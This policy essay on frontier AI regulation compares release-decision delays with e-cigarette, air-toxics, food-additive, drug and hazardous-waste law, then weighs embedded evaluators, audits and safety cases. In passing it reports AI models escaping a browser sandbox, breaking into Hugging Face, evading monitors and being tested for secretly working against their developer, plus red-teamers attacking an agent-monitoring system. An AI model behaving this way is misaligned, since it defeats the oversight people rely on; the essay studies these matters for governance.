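The United States has no statute requiring government testing before release, but the executive branch has gained considerable influence over releases, and no published standard limits how it uses that influence. It has mostly delayed or restricted access for a few weeks. Developers still design the safeguards and propose when to release.

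In Britain, the developer decided whether to have a model tested and whether to release it, though the US government could influence whether AISI got access. The British government learned a lot about what frontier models can do and made much of it public, but it could not require a company to act on the findings.

A British law could give AISI the right to test any frontier model offered in the country. That would have helped if Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from testing for its own reasons. If Washington objected to the testing, the company would have to defy one of the two governments or keep the model out of Britain.

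## Does delay hand the decision to the developer?

When a regulator delays, the company makes the decision if it may sell its product until someone objects, but the delay keeps the product off the market if the company must wait for approval. Older cases from American regulation show both effects. Most frontier models are released under the first arrangement, although governments and courts also have some influence.

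The argument that delay favours the developer has five steps:

1. When a model is ready, someone has to decide whether to release it, even if no rule exists.
2. Release is lawful unless a law forbids it.
3. The regulator has not said how much risk is too much.
4. The developer's own judgement therefore settles the matter.
5. What developers do in the meantime may become the model for the later rule.

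Several writers have made parts of this argument. After Anthropic restricted Mythos, Just Security asked what would happen if the next such model came from a lab whose leaders preferred to release it broadly and quickly. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Digital fairness, AI self-regulation and the limits of voluntary safety framework* warns that without shared thresholds, a company may find it easier to change how it defines, scores or tests a risk than to delay an important model. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) concludes that the public cannot rely on developers' self-regulation, though it studies only one company's framework.

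Nobody can avoid the decision, because holding a model back is also a choice. If the regulator has not decided, the law's default determines whether the developer may release the model, and a small change in drafting can reverse that default. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed federal framework under which the government's AI testing centre would have to evaluate models before release. But the centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. A staff shortage at the centre could therefore allow a developer to release a model without the required evaluation.

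Governments have said little about how much risk is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical way to certify high-risk AI, argues that acceptable failure rates need a public decision and that no major jurisdiction has made one. The older cases are more useful for understanding what companies and regulators do while they wait for such a decision.

### What e-cigarette makers did with the extra time

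Congress meant to keep new tobacco products off the market until the FDA had reviewed them. Under a 2009 law, a company must show that selling its product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA has 180 days to decide. If the agency takes longer, the product is still illegal to sell, as Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) points out.

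E-cigarettes came under this law only in August 2016, when an FDA rule extended it to about 25,000 more products. This made all the newly covered products illegal, so the FDA promised to delay enforcing the requirement. E-cigarette makers eventually had until November 2018 to apply, and those that applied could keep selling until November 2019. In August 2017, the FDA moved the application deadline to 2022 and let products stay on sale until it reached a decision, with no time limit.

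Health groups sued, and in May 2019 Judge Paul Grimm of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland struck down the postponement because the FDA had not consulted the public first (*American Academy of Pediatrics v. Food and Drug Administration*). The FDA had relied on *Heckler v. Chaney*, the lethal-injection case. Grimm replied that *Heckler* lets an agency spare particular products from a requirement but not suspend the whole requirement for years. FDA Law Blog's *Holidays and Red Herrings* quotes him saying the delay gave manufacturers "a holiday from meeting the obligations of the law".

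Meanwhile, many more teenagers had started vaping. The table combines national survey figures from *Tobacco Product Use Among High School Students* and *E-cigarette Use among Middle and High School Students* (Wang, Neff and colleagues, 2020).

| Year | High-school students who used e-cigarettes | Could companies have sold existing products under the timetable dropped in August 2017? |
|---|---|---|
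| 2017 | 11.7% | Yes |
| 2018 | 20.8% | Yes, until November |
| 2019 | 27.5% | Until November, if they had applied |
| 2020 | 19.6% | Only with FDA approval |

The 2017 postponement can't directly explain most of the rise, because more than half of it had happened by the spring 2018 survey, when the same products would have been in the shops anyway. The distant deadline may have encouraged companies to spend more on flavours and advertising, but the survey can't show that. Wang, Neff and colleagues name flavours and new product designs among several causes.

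The delay could have mattered more in 2019, because without it, products with no application would have had to leave the market in November 2018. But the earlier deadline would have pushed more companies to apply, and those companies could have kept selling.

The drop in 2020 doesn't show that the court solved the problem either, because students answered that survey between January and March, before the court's deadline for applications. By then, an outbreak of vaping-related lung injuries had frightened many people, the market leader Juul had withdrawn most of its flavours, and Congress had raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21.

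It is much clearer that companies used the delay to avoid review. When Judge Grimm of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland set new deadlines in July 2019, he found "a shockingly low rate of filings" and expected companies to keep stalling unless they had a deadline. The industry claimed it needed more guidance before it could apply, but the FDA answered that it had already authorised more than a thousand other tobacco products under the statute alone.

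The FDA had a reason to avoid a sudden ban, which might have sent some adults back to cigarettes. Grimm took this seriously and gave companies the ten months the FDA suggested, rather than the four the health groups wanted. But the FDA admitted that it had too little data to know how well e-cigarettes help smokers quit. Companies have to address that question in their applications, so when the FDA postponed the applications, it also postponed evidence it needed.

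Years on the market didn't guarantee approval. The FDA later refused applications for millions of products, mostly flavoured e-cigarettes, and by July 2026 it had authorised only 45 e-cigarettes.

In May 2026, though, the FDA announced another deferral. It generally won't enforce the approval requirement against e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches whose makers have filed an application that passes a first check for completeness. This is stricter than the 2017 policy, which let companies sell for years before they applied. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and other groups sued in July. *Vape Group, Makers Want In On FDA E-Cig Enforcement Suit* (Curley, 2026) reports that by October an industry group and two manufacturers were asking to defend the policy in court. The statute still forbids selling these products without approval, so the default in practice depends on what officials enforce.

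### A standard too strict to use

In 1970, Congress told the EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and limit them with "an ample margin of safety to protect public health". By 1990, the EPA had listed eight pollutants and finished standards for seven of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026). At that pace, the EPA would have needed 540 years to cover the 189 pollutants that Congress itself then listed.

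For many substances that cause cancer, scientists could not identify any completely safe level. Read literally, the law might have required the EPA to ban all emissions of these substances and close factories that people depended on. Once the EPA listed a pollutant, it had to set a standard for it, so it could avoid the problem by not listing one.

Factories could emit unlisted pollutants without meeting a federal standard for their toxicity, though state laws and the rules on ordinary pollution limited some of these emissions. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* puts toxic emissions at more than 2.7 billion pounds (about 1.2 million tonnes) a year and estimates that they may have caused 1,000 to 3,000 cancer deaths each year. Even strict rules would have left some pollution, so the delay can't account for all of those deaths.

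The emissions figure came from reports that a 1986 law required companies to make. Supporters of California's SB 53 hope that disclosure will likewise provide the evidence for later limits.

In 1990, Congress told the EPA to stop working out a safe level first and instead base its limits for large sources on what good equipment could achieve. An existing plant generally had to match the average of the cleanest 12% of plants in its category. The EPA would then check whether the remaining risk was too high. The agency has since issued standards for more than 230 categories of source, although the Congressional Research Service's *Air Toxics* records that it fell behind the schedule Congress had set.

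The rule here did come from company practice, but it was based on what the best companies did. A similar approach to AI could require more than any developer now does. In the ratings by Stelling and colleagues, a framework combining every company's best practices would have scored well above any existing one.

The AI laws so far draw more on the form of the companies' rules than on their best practices. Every policy METR examined in August 2024 used capability thresholds, and the EU's Code later required developers to define tiers by capability. This order suggests that companies influenced the Code, but its drafters may also have chosen capabilities because nobody could estimate the risks well.

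### Ingredients nobody has to report

Since 1958, American companies have needed FDA approval for new food additives, but not for ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). A company can decide for itself that an ingredient qualifies, and it doesn't have to tell the FDA. If it does send a notice and the FDA has doubts, the company can ask the FDA to stop the evaluation, and can still go on selling the ingredient.

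In 2013, Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined 451 of these voluntary notices to see who had judged the ingredients safe. In every case, it was an employee of the manufacturer, an employee of a consultancy the manufacturer had chosen, or a panel picked by one of the two. Nobody could study the companies that had not notified the FDA.

This makes it hard to say how much harm the exemption has caused. In 2022, nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating Daily Harvest's frozen lentil crumbles, and the company blamed an ingredient called tara flour. The FDA had never assessed tara flour, and in 2024 it concluded that the ingredient did not qualify as GRAS. A notice might not have prevented the illnesses, since little was known about tara flour, but it would have given the FDA a chance to ask for evidence.

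Congress gave companies this choice when it created the exemption, and the FDA's slowness helped them keep it. The FDA proposed the voluntary system in 1997 and didn't finalize it until 2016. A 2010 government audit found that the system left gaps in what the FDA and the public knew, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

In August 2026, the FDA proposed to make the notices compulsory. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026) explains that companies could still sell an ingredient before sending the notice and while the FDA reviewed it. The FDA would learn more, but a company could still go ahead if the FDA did not respond. Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026) describes the proposal as a reversal of the FDA's long-standing position. Some critics doubt that the FDA has the authority to require notices, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS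 Notification for Food Substances* (2026).

### New drugs: the company waits

American drug law once worked much like the proposed AI framework with a deadline. Under a 1938 act, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected.

In September 1960, the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly told it that the application was incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. By the time Richardson-Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962, doctors had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. If Kelsey had let the review period run out without responding, the drug would have gone on sale in the United States.

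Later that year, Congress reversed the default. A company now needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new drug, even if the agency misses its deadline.

This delay can harm patients. William Wardell, a pharmacologist who popularised the term "drug lag", estimated in the 1970s that practolol, a heart drug then sold in Britain but not in the United States, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol also damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The net harm from delay is therefore hard to measure. Slow reviewers also did not cause all of the lag, because the 1962 law required companies to prove that their drugs worked, which took longer trials.

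Drug companies lose sales every month that they wait for approval. In 1992, they agreed to pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers and decide faster, whereas e-cigarette makers did little to get a quicker decision. Critics worry that the fees make the FDA too eager to please the drug industry.

### Who wants a quick decision?

An example with invented numbers shows why companies behave so differently. Suppose a product earns a company 10 a month and is worth another 5 a month to customers. The company expects to pay for a tenth of any harm. The regulator takes a year to decide, and the company can sell the product in the meantime.

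| Harm per month | Company's gain over the year | Total gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 115 | 132 |
| 20 | 96 | −60 |

The company profits from the delay even if the product does more harm than good, so it has little reason to hurry the regulator or provide evidence. If it had to wait for approval, it would earn nothing during that year. The maker of the safer product would then lose 115 and would want to prove its case as soon as possible.

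With these numbers, banning the product while the regulator decides is better for society only if the chance that it is the more harmful kind is above about 69%. If the more harmful kind also did lasting damage, so that a year's sales left society worse off by 600 instead of 60, that figure would fall to 18%. The case for making a company wait is therefore strongest when the harm is hard to reverse.

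*The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* proposes making frontier developers wait to deploy each model until an independent body has audited it against a defined safety standard. A regulator could block a model that failed. But governments have put off setting that standard. If they made developers wait without one, the wait might be indefinite, and officials might face the same dilemma as the EPA, which had a duty too strict to apply.

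### Did the developer always hold the decision?

One objection is that a regulator can't hand over a decision it never had. This is true of most American law on frontier models. Congress has never required government approval for a release, so its inaction leaves the decision with developers. The FDA, by contrast, had a legal duty to review e-cigarettes but let companies keep selling them for several more years without review. The EU similarly postponed duties in its high-risk AI rules after their start date had been set.

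The distinction matters more for blame than for the result. Developers' legal freedom may not have changed much, but their decisions are more consequential now that the models are more dangerous. In 2023, no developer had to decide whether to release a model that could break out of a widely used browser on its own, as GPT-6 Astra later did.

### What else restrains a company?

Even if no regulator sets a threshold, a company that causes harm may have to pay for it. Strong liability could therefore achieve much of what a public threshold would. In the earlier example of an interim safeguard, a developer that bore a tenth of the harm would adopt the safeguard only if the chance of danger was above 53%. If courts made it pay for half, that figure would fall to about 11%, much closer to the 5% that is best for society.

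Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Victims also have to prove that the model caused the harm, which would be difficult if an attacker had used several models and deleted the records.

Payment can also come late. Juul agreed in 2022 and 2023 to pay states about $900 million over its marketing to young people, several years after teenage vaping surged. The tobacco company Altria had paid $12.8 billion for about a third of Juul years earlier.

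Insurers could charge careless developers more, but some would rather not cover the risk. In late 2025, the Financial Times reported that several American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. Customers care most about failures that hurt them, so a bank will complain if a model leaks its data but has much less reason to check whether the same model could help someone attack a hospital.

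Investors may push in the other direction. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the argument that the investors and computing suppliers behind expensive training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns.

The threat of later enforcement may also lead a cautious company to do more than the written rules require. The European Commission can now fine a developer or have a model withdrawn, and California has sued OpenAI under much older laws. But each company has to guess what a regulator or court will later call unreasonable, and a bolder one may guess differently.

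### Silence can also empower officials

Officials may still use their existing powers to intervene when there is no published threshold. The US government did this in 2026 when it forced two Anthropic models offline and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Neither developer was free to follow only its own judgement, so delay does not always hand the decision to the developer.

Officials can intervene in only a few cases, and they may act after a model's release. The developer still chooses when to propose a launch and what safeguards to use, and those choices stand unless someone with enough power objects. Without a public standard, officials and the developer can bargain, and outsiders can't easily tell who conceded.

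The FDA's new e-cigarette policy also gives companies more freedom and the FDA more informal power. The FDA plans to publish a list of products against which it generally won't enforce the law. Companies can sell the listed products, but the products are still illegal, so the companies depend on the FDA not changing its mind.

### Should the people who know most decide?

Developers usually know more about their models than regulators do. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the classic case for using such knowledge in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under their model of enforced self-regulation, a company writes rules to suit its own business, and a public agency approves them and can punish violations. This can produce better rules than an agency could write alone and keep up with a changing industry.

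*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) expects developers to remain essential for evaluating capabilities and reporting misuse, but warns against treating their duties as a complete substitute for authority held by others. Ayres and Braithwaite's model of enforced self-regulation likewise gave the agency the power to reject a company's rules. California and the EU have adopted part of that model but left out the agency's approval.

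Delay itself also gives companies some of their advantage in knowledge. The FDA knew less about e-cigarettes because it had let companies put off their applications, and it knows nothing about some food ingredients because companies never had to report them. If regulators lack information because nobody required developers to provide it, that lack would be an odd reason to let developers decide.

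### When does delay favour the company?

The cases suggest four conditions under which a company benefits from delay.

| Condition | Why it helps the company | Does it hold for frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| The company can sell until someone objects | It earns money while the regulator decides | Mostly, though US officials have sometimes intervened |
| The release is hard to reverse | A later rule can't undo it | Yes for open-weight models, only partly for others |
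| The company holds most of the evidence | The regulator can't tell how dangerous it is to wait | Yes, although outside testers see some models |
| The company pays for little of the harm | It risks less by going ahead | Probably for the largest harms, but courts have hardly tested this |

Of the four conditions, the permissive default matters most. Drug companies also hold most of the evidence about their products, and a drug can do permanent damage, but delay doesn't help these companies because they can't sell a drug while they wait for approval. The other three conditions affect how much a company gains from a permissive default and how much the public may lose.

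Frontier models differ most in how easy they are to withdraw. An order like the one against Fable 5 can stop further use of a model that runs on the developer's own computers, though it can't undo an attack that has already happened. No order can take back every copy of an open-weight model.

Delay also leaves more decisions to developers when they release models quickly. OpenAI launched flagship models in June, September and November 2026. If a regulator had started work on a threshold that June and taken a year, OpenAI would have made at least three release decisions before the threshold was set.

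## Which interim safeguards have been proposed, and what would each do?

An interim safeguard limits the risk from frontier models while the final threshold is undecided. In 2026, developers, researchers, campaigners and the Hungarian government proposed safeguards including audits and outside inspectors based at the company. An older idea from American environmental law, a restriction that starts automatically if the regulator is late, could also work for AI. These measures differ in who sets the threshold in the meantime, what happens if nobody acts, who checks the developer, and when they end.

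### A ban that starts if the regulator is late

In 1976, Congress gave the EPA 18 months to regulate hazardous waste, and the agency took about three and a half years. When Congress amended the law in 1984, it banned companies from disposing of untreated hazardous waste on land. The ban started automatically for one group of wastes after another, under clauses that lawyers called "hammers". The EPA could replace each ban with a treatment standard, and companies could still bury waste that met it.

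| Group of wastes | Date | If the EPA had not acted |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 1986 | Ban |
| Wastes that California had already restricted | July 1987 | Ban |
| First third of the remaining listed wastes | August 1988 | Landfill only at better-built sites, if the producer certified that it had no practical alternative |
| Second third | June 1989 | The same |
| Last third, and anything left over | May 1990 | Ban |

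The EPA issued rules by each of these dates. It postponed some wastes from the first two thirds, so the milder restriction applied to them for a time, but by May 1990 it had set standards for hundreds of wastes. The older law on toxic air pollution let factories keep emitting while the agency decided, and under that law the agency finished standards for seven pollutants in 20 years.

The automatic ban only partly explains the difference. For waste, the EPA could base its standards on what the best available treatment achieved, without first having to find a safe level. The law also let the agency postpone a ban for up to two years if the country had too few treatment plants, and it did so for dioxins.

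Working to a deadline may also have led to mistakes. In 1992, a federal appeals court struck down parts of the last rule because they let companies dilute some wastes without properly treating the toxic substances in them. Congress loosened some of the resulting requirements four years later.

### A provisional threshold for AI

A legislature could use the same design for frontier models. Suppose a law gives an agency until January 2028 to decide how good at hacking a model may be before its developer needs approved safeguards. If the agency missed that date, a provisional threshold in the law would take effect. Developers could not then release a model that breaks into more than 10 of 40 standard test networks unless its safeguards block 95% of hacking requests in a government test. The provisional threshold would expire after 18 months, or earlier if the agency set its own.

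If a provisional threshold took effect automatically when the agency was late, nobody would have to sue the agency for the delay, as health groups did over lead dust. Developers would also have a reason to help the agency finish, because they would lose sales if the provisional threshold was too strict.

The weakness of a provisional threshold is that legislators writing the law in 2026 might choose a level that every harmless coding assistant exceeds by 2028. But the threshold only has to be tolerable for a short time. A permanent ban on burying any untreated hazardous waste would have been far too strict for some wastes, but the EPA replaced the ban with standards that companies could meet.

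That reply is less convincing for AI. Companies already knew how to burn or neutralise many hazardous wastes in 1984, whereas nobody knows how to make a frontier model reliably safe against determined attackers. An agency might work hard and still have nothing better to put in place by the deadline. If the provisional level was very strict, the agency might rush out a weak rule to avoid it. If the level suited developers, they would have no reason to want a permanent one. A power to grant short postponements, like the EPA's, would reduce the damage from a badly chosen level, but the agency could also use it to defer again.

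The expiry date protects against a provisional rule becoming permanent, but it also lets developers wait the rule out. Suppose a model would earn its developer 10 a month, and meeting the provisional threshold would cost 30. If fewer than three months remain, the developer does better to delay the release until the rule has expired. In general:

months a developer would wait = cost of complying ÷ monthly earnings

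If complying cost 120, the developer would wait up to 12 months. An 18-month rule would therefore change its safeguards only in the rule's first six months. Competition would shorten the wait, because a rival that complied could take the developer's customers.

An expiry date takes effect automatically if the legislature does nothing. In this example, developers go back to setting the threshold after 18 months. A law could instead keep the provisional threshold until the agency replaced it, but then a poorly chosen threshold might last for decades.

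### Evaluators with desks and badges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to a different safeguard, "embedded evaluators". These outside teams would have desks, badges, company laptops and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. Constantin reports that they would be free to publish their findings. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

The case for embedding outside evaluators is that testing only the finished model is too late to catch some problems that arise during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator.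 But the outside investigation of the break-in supports the argument. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered worse than a human's.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow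 redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs the company's approval to publish. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

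OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Their agreements are narrower:

| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
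| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The blogger thezvi makes the most detailed criticism in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge. The agreements are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce's pilot is six weeks long, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the plan as a retreat from the pledge. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. The magazine's parent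 company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself conceded that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a statement in which OpenAI tied the agreements to the White House Accord, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. OpenAI did not present the agreements as fulfilling Altman's pledge. It also calls them a first phase, and Transluce may return in early 2027 for about eight weeks with broader access.

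The assessors won one useful right, the freedom to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". If an employee tells Apollo something important and OpenAI refuses to confirm it formally, Apollo can't publish it without independent evidence. But it can report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing without knowing what it was.

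Some of the limits are reasonable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

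By early December, outside checking had already produced results. METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. In October, it also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities that OpenAI's staff had apparently missed.

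But no evaluator can stop a release under these agreements. The developer still sets the threshold and chooses who checks it. According to Martino Lena, Hungary's proposal would put EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, so a company could no longer pick a friendly evaluator. The teams would still need a threshold to apply, and under the Code of Practice the developer sets that threshold.

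### What would an auditor check against?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, tried to design a whole profession of AI auditors. Their auditors would have secure access to confidential information and would examine the company as well as its models, including how it protects them from theft and who makes its safety decisions. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

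- At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. This was the best existing practice in January 2026, and the proposal recommends it as a minimum for all frontier AI.
- At the second, they see more confidential material, depend less on the company's word and look at risks across the organisation. The proposal recommends this soon for the most advanced developers.
- The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

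The levels measure how thorough the audit is, not how safe the model is. A fourth-level audit could establish beyond doubt that a developer had followed its own safety threshold, even if that threshold was very lax.

Brundage and his colleagues partly address this by proposing that auditors compare a company's practices with regulations and the industry's best practice as well as with its own policies. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that supervises American accountants, with standards that the government would have to approve. The value of these audits would depend heavily on the quality of best practice, which Stelling and colleagues found lacking even when they combined the best parts of every framework. An audit against that benchmark would still identify a developer that did much less than its rivals.

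The design usefully makes audit findings expire. AI systems change constantly, so each finding would include the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they are no longer met. For example, a developer couldn't keep citing an auditor's approval of a model's safeguards after retraining the model.

The proposal's dozens of contributors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the organisations that OpenAI later hired. These employees know the practical problems well, but their employers would also gain work if auditing became normal. Because auditors could become dependent on the companies that pay them, the proposal calls for disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies, and research into other ways to pay auditors.

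### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If one were required, the developer would have to make that argument itself before proceeding, whereas an auditor starts from what the company already does. In its November post on human control, OpenAI wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each shared capability threshold, which would in effect require a safety case before training continued.

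OpenAI already prepares safety cases for its own models. The four claims that Apollo is testing, as thezvi quotes them from OpenAI's announcement, show how the reasoning can work:

1. Training did not reward the model for undermining its developer's controls.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it to do so.
3. The model has not attempted it while working inside the company.
4. If it did, monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

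The third claim depends on the fourth. If monitors can't detect an attempt, a clean record shows only that they have reported nothing. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when testers told it to, so the third claim would deserve little weight until there was evidence for the fourth. A good safety case makes this kind of dependency obvious, which a list of test scores may not.

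The requirement would also reverse the default, because a developer that couldn't make its case would have to stop training. The developer would then have the same incentive as a drug company to produce evidence. The requirement would apply before release, when a model like the one that broke into Hugging Face can already cause damage.

Someone still has to decide whether a safety case is good enough. If the developer accepts its own, little has changed from the Preparedness Framework. Other industries leave that decision to a regulator. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, Britain required operators to submit safety cases for their offshore installations, which may not operate until the regulator has accepted the safety cases. OpenAI's proposal doesn't yet say who would make that decision.

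### Making hidden choices visible

A regulator that isn't ready to judge these arguments could at least require developers to show where they used their own judgement. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy, owned by the AI Office, of the points in a model's life at which developers make choices that science alone can't settle. The taxonomy could follow the stages of the EU's Code of Practice, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Developers would state what they chose at each point and why.

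One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to count Astra's refusals as successes in some capability tests. Another is its decision to release Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, relying mainly on the model's good behaviour instead. Better monitoring tools would help, but they wouldn't determine how much loss of monitoring is acceptable. Her third example is Anthropic, which withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's testers and then, days later, promised to let evaluators into its offices. Both decisions may have been defensible, but no rule required Anthropic to explain either.

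With such a record, the AI Office could see that five developers count refusals as successes and one counts them as failures, and ask the sixth why. A developer could still disclose a lax approach and keep using it. Martino Lena accepts this because she thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so fast. Her proposal would give a future regulator a list of the choices it needs to make, but until the regulator made them, people would remain exposed to developers' bad choices.

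In the United States, outsiders can't see which models the government wants to test. De Mooy would keep the tests classified but publish a screen, the level of computing power or capability at which the government would review a model. Companies should be able to predict before training ends whether their models will be reviewed. A developer could try to stay just below a public threshold, and she concedes that this is easy if the threshold is based on compute, since later fine-tuning can make a model much more capable at little cost. She would therefore combine the screen with capability tests, checks for changes after training, and a power to update the criteria.

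Her plan would also limit the government. A review would have a maximum length and end in one of five decisions: release, release with conditions, limited release, a short delay to gather specific evidence, or a restriction under a named law. The government would have to give written reasons, and the developer could appeal. If the review ran out of time, the developer could release the model.

Release by default is the opposite of the hazardous-waste rule. De Mooy worries about officials who hold a model back without published criteria or a clear way to get the hold lifted, as Commerce did with Anthropic's models in June. But release by default benefits a developer when testers are overworked or its model is unusually hard to evaluate. She replies that the government could still restrict the model if it could name a legal power to do so. That power is doubtful at present, so Congress would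 probably have to supply a better one for this default to be safe.

### Plans for a federal regulator

Congress has several plans to choose from. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, according to De Mooy, combine transparency duties, independent audits and security testing. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about reports of serious incidents. These measures would give the government more evidence, but an audit or test can hold back a dangerous model only if someone also sets a pass mark and a consequence for failing.

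Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. Anthropic's goes beyond disclosure. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Developers would publish risk reports at least every six months and hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The government would review the criteria for coverage every year. A rating and assignment system would help match developers with evaluators, to stop developers from shopping for lenient ones. No such system exists yet, so Anthropic chose its own evaluator, METR.

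Companies that draft their own regulation may propose duties that they already fulfil and smaller rivals can't afford, and call the result strict. But they also know more than anyone about which duties are practical. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a plan meant to use that knowledge without letting the companies write the rules.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that developers keep writing safety frameworks, but that a federal regulator set minimum standards for them. Government examiners would separately check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. California and Illinois lack the second check, which would catch the lax developer in the hospital-hacking example if the federal standard covered such attacks.

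Private auditors could eventually help with the first check but could never take over the second. Developers would pay the auditors' fees into a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. A clean audit would not protect a developer from being sued.

ARI illustrated its plan with a fictional company, Unicorn AI. Forty-five days before Unicorn starts using a new model internally, it notifies the government, whose testers get 30 days with a version that has no safeguards. If the testers find nothing, Unicorn may go ahead, although they can ask in writing for more time. In the example, they find that the model crosses a hacking threshold that it had fallen just short of in Unicorn's own tests. Unicorn must then halt the internal launch and strengthen its safeguards. The regulator later requires every developer to use the better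 testing method.

By default, ARI's plan allows a launch if the testers raise no objection and blocks it if there is a dispute about whether the safeguards are adequate. Understaffed testers might find nothing because they had too little time, so the plan depends heavily on Congress funding them well.

Senior officials could order an immediate halt to address dangers that the standards failed to anticipate. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm to do so. Under this rule, the 12 June order against Anthropic's models would have ended on 15 June unless Commerce had petitioned a court to extend it.

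The minimum standards could change, but never in a way that reduced the public's margin of safety. This would stop companies from lobbying for a weaker rule every year. It could also lock in a mistake if the first standard required an expensive safeguard against a danger that turned out to be small. ARI would guard against this by ending the whole system after nine years unless Congress renewed it. But if Congress were deadlocked in the ninth year, the standards would lapse even if they were working.

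The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a smaller proposal that would leave Executive Order 14409 in place. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified threshold and determines which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the evaluation standards. These centres have secure buildings and don't depend on developers for money.

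The centres depend on the government and already work with the agencies whose decisions they would be assessing. The federation sees those relationships as an advantage because they would let the centres start quickly. The centres would be better placed to find a technical error than to tell an agency that it was asking the wrong question. The federation also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models, so that a hospital or power company could at least learn how to qualify.

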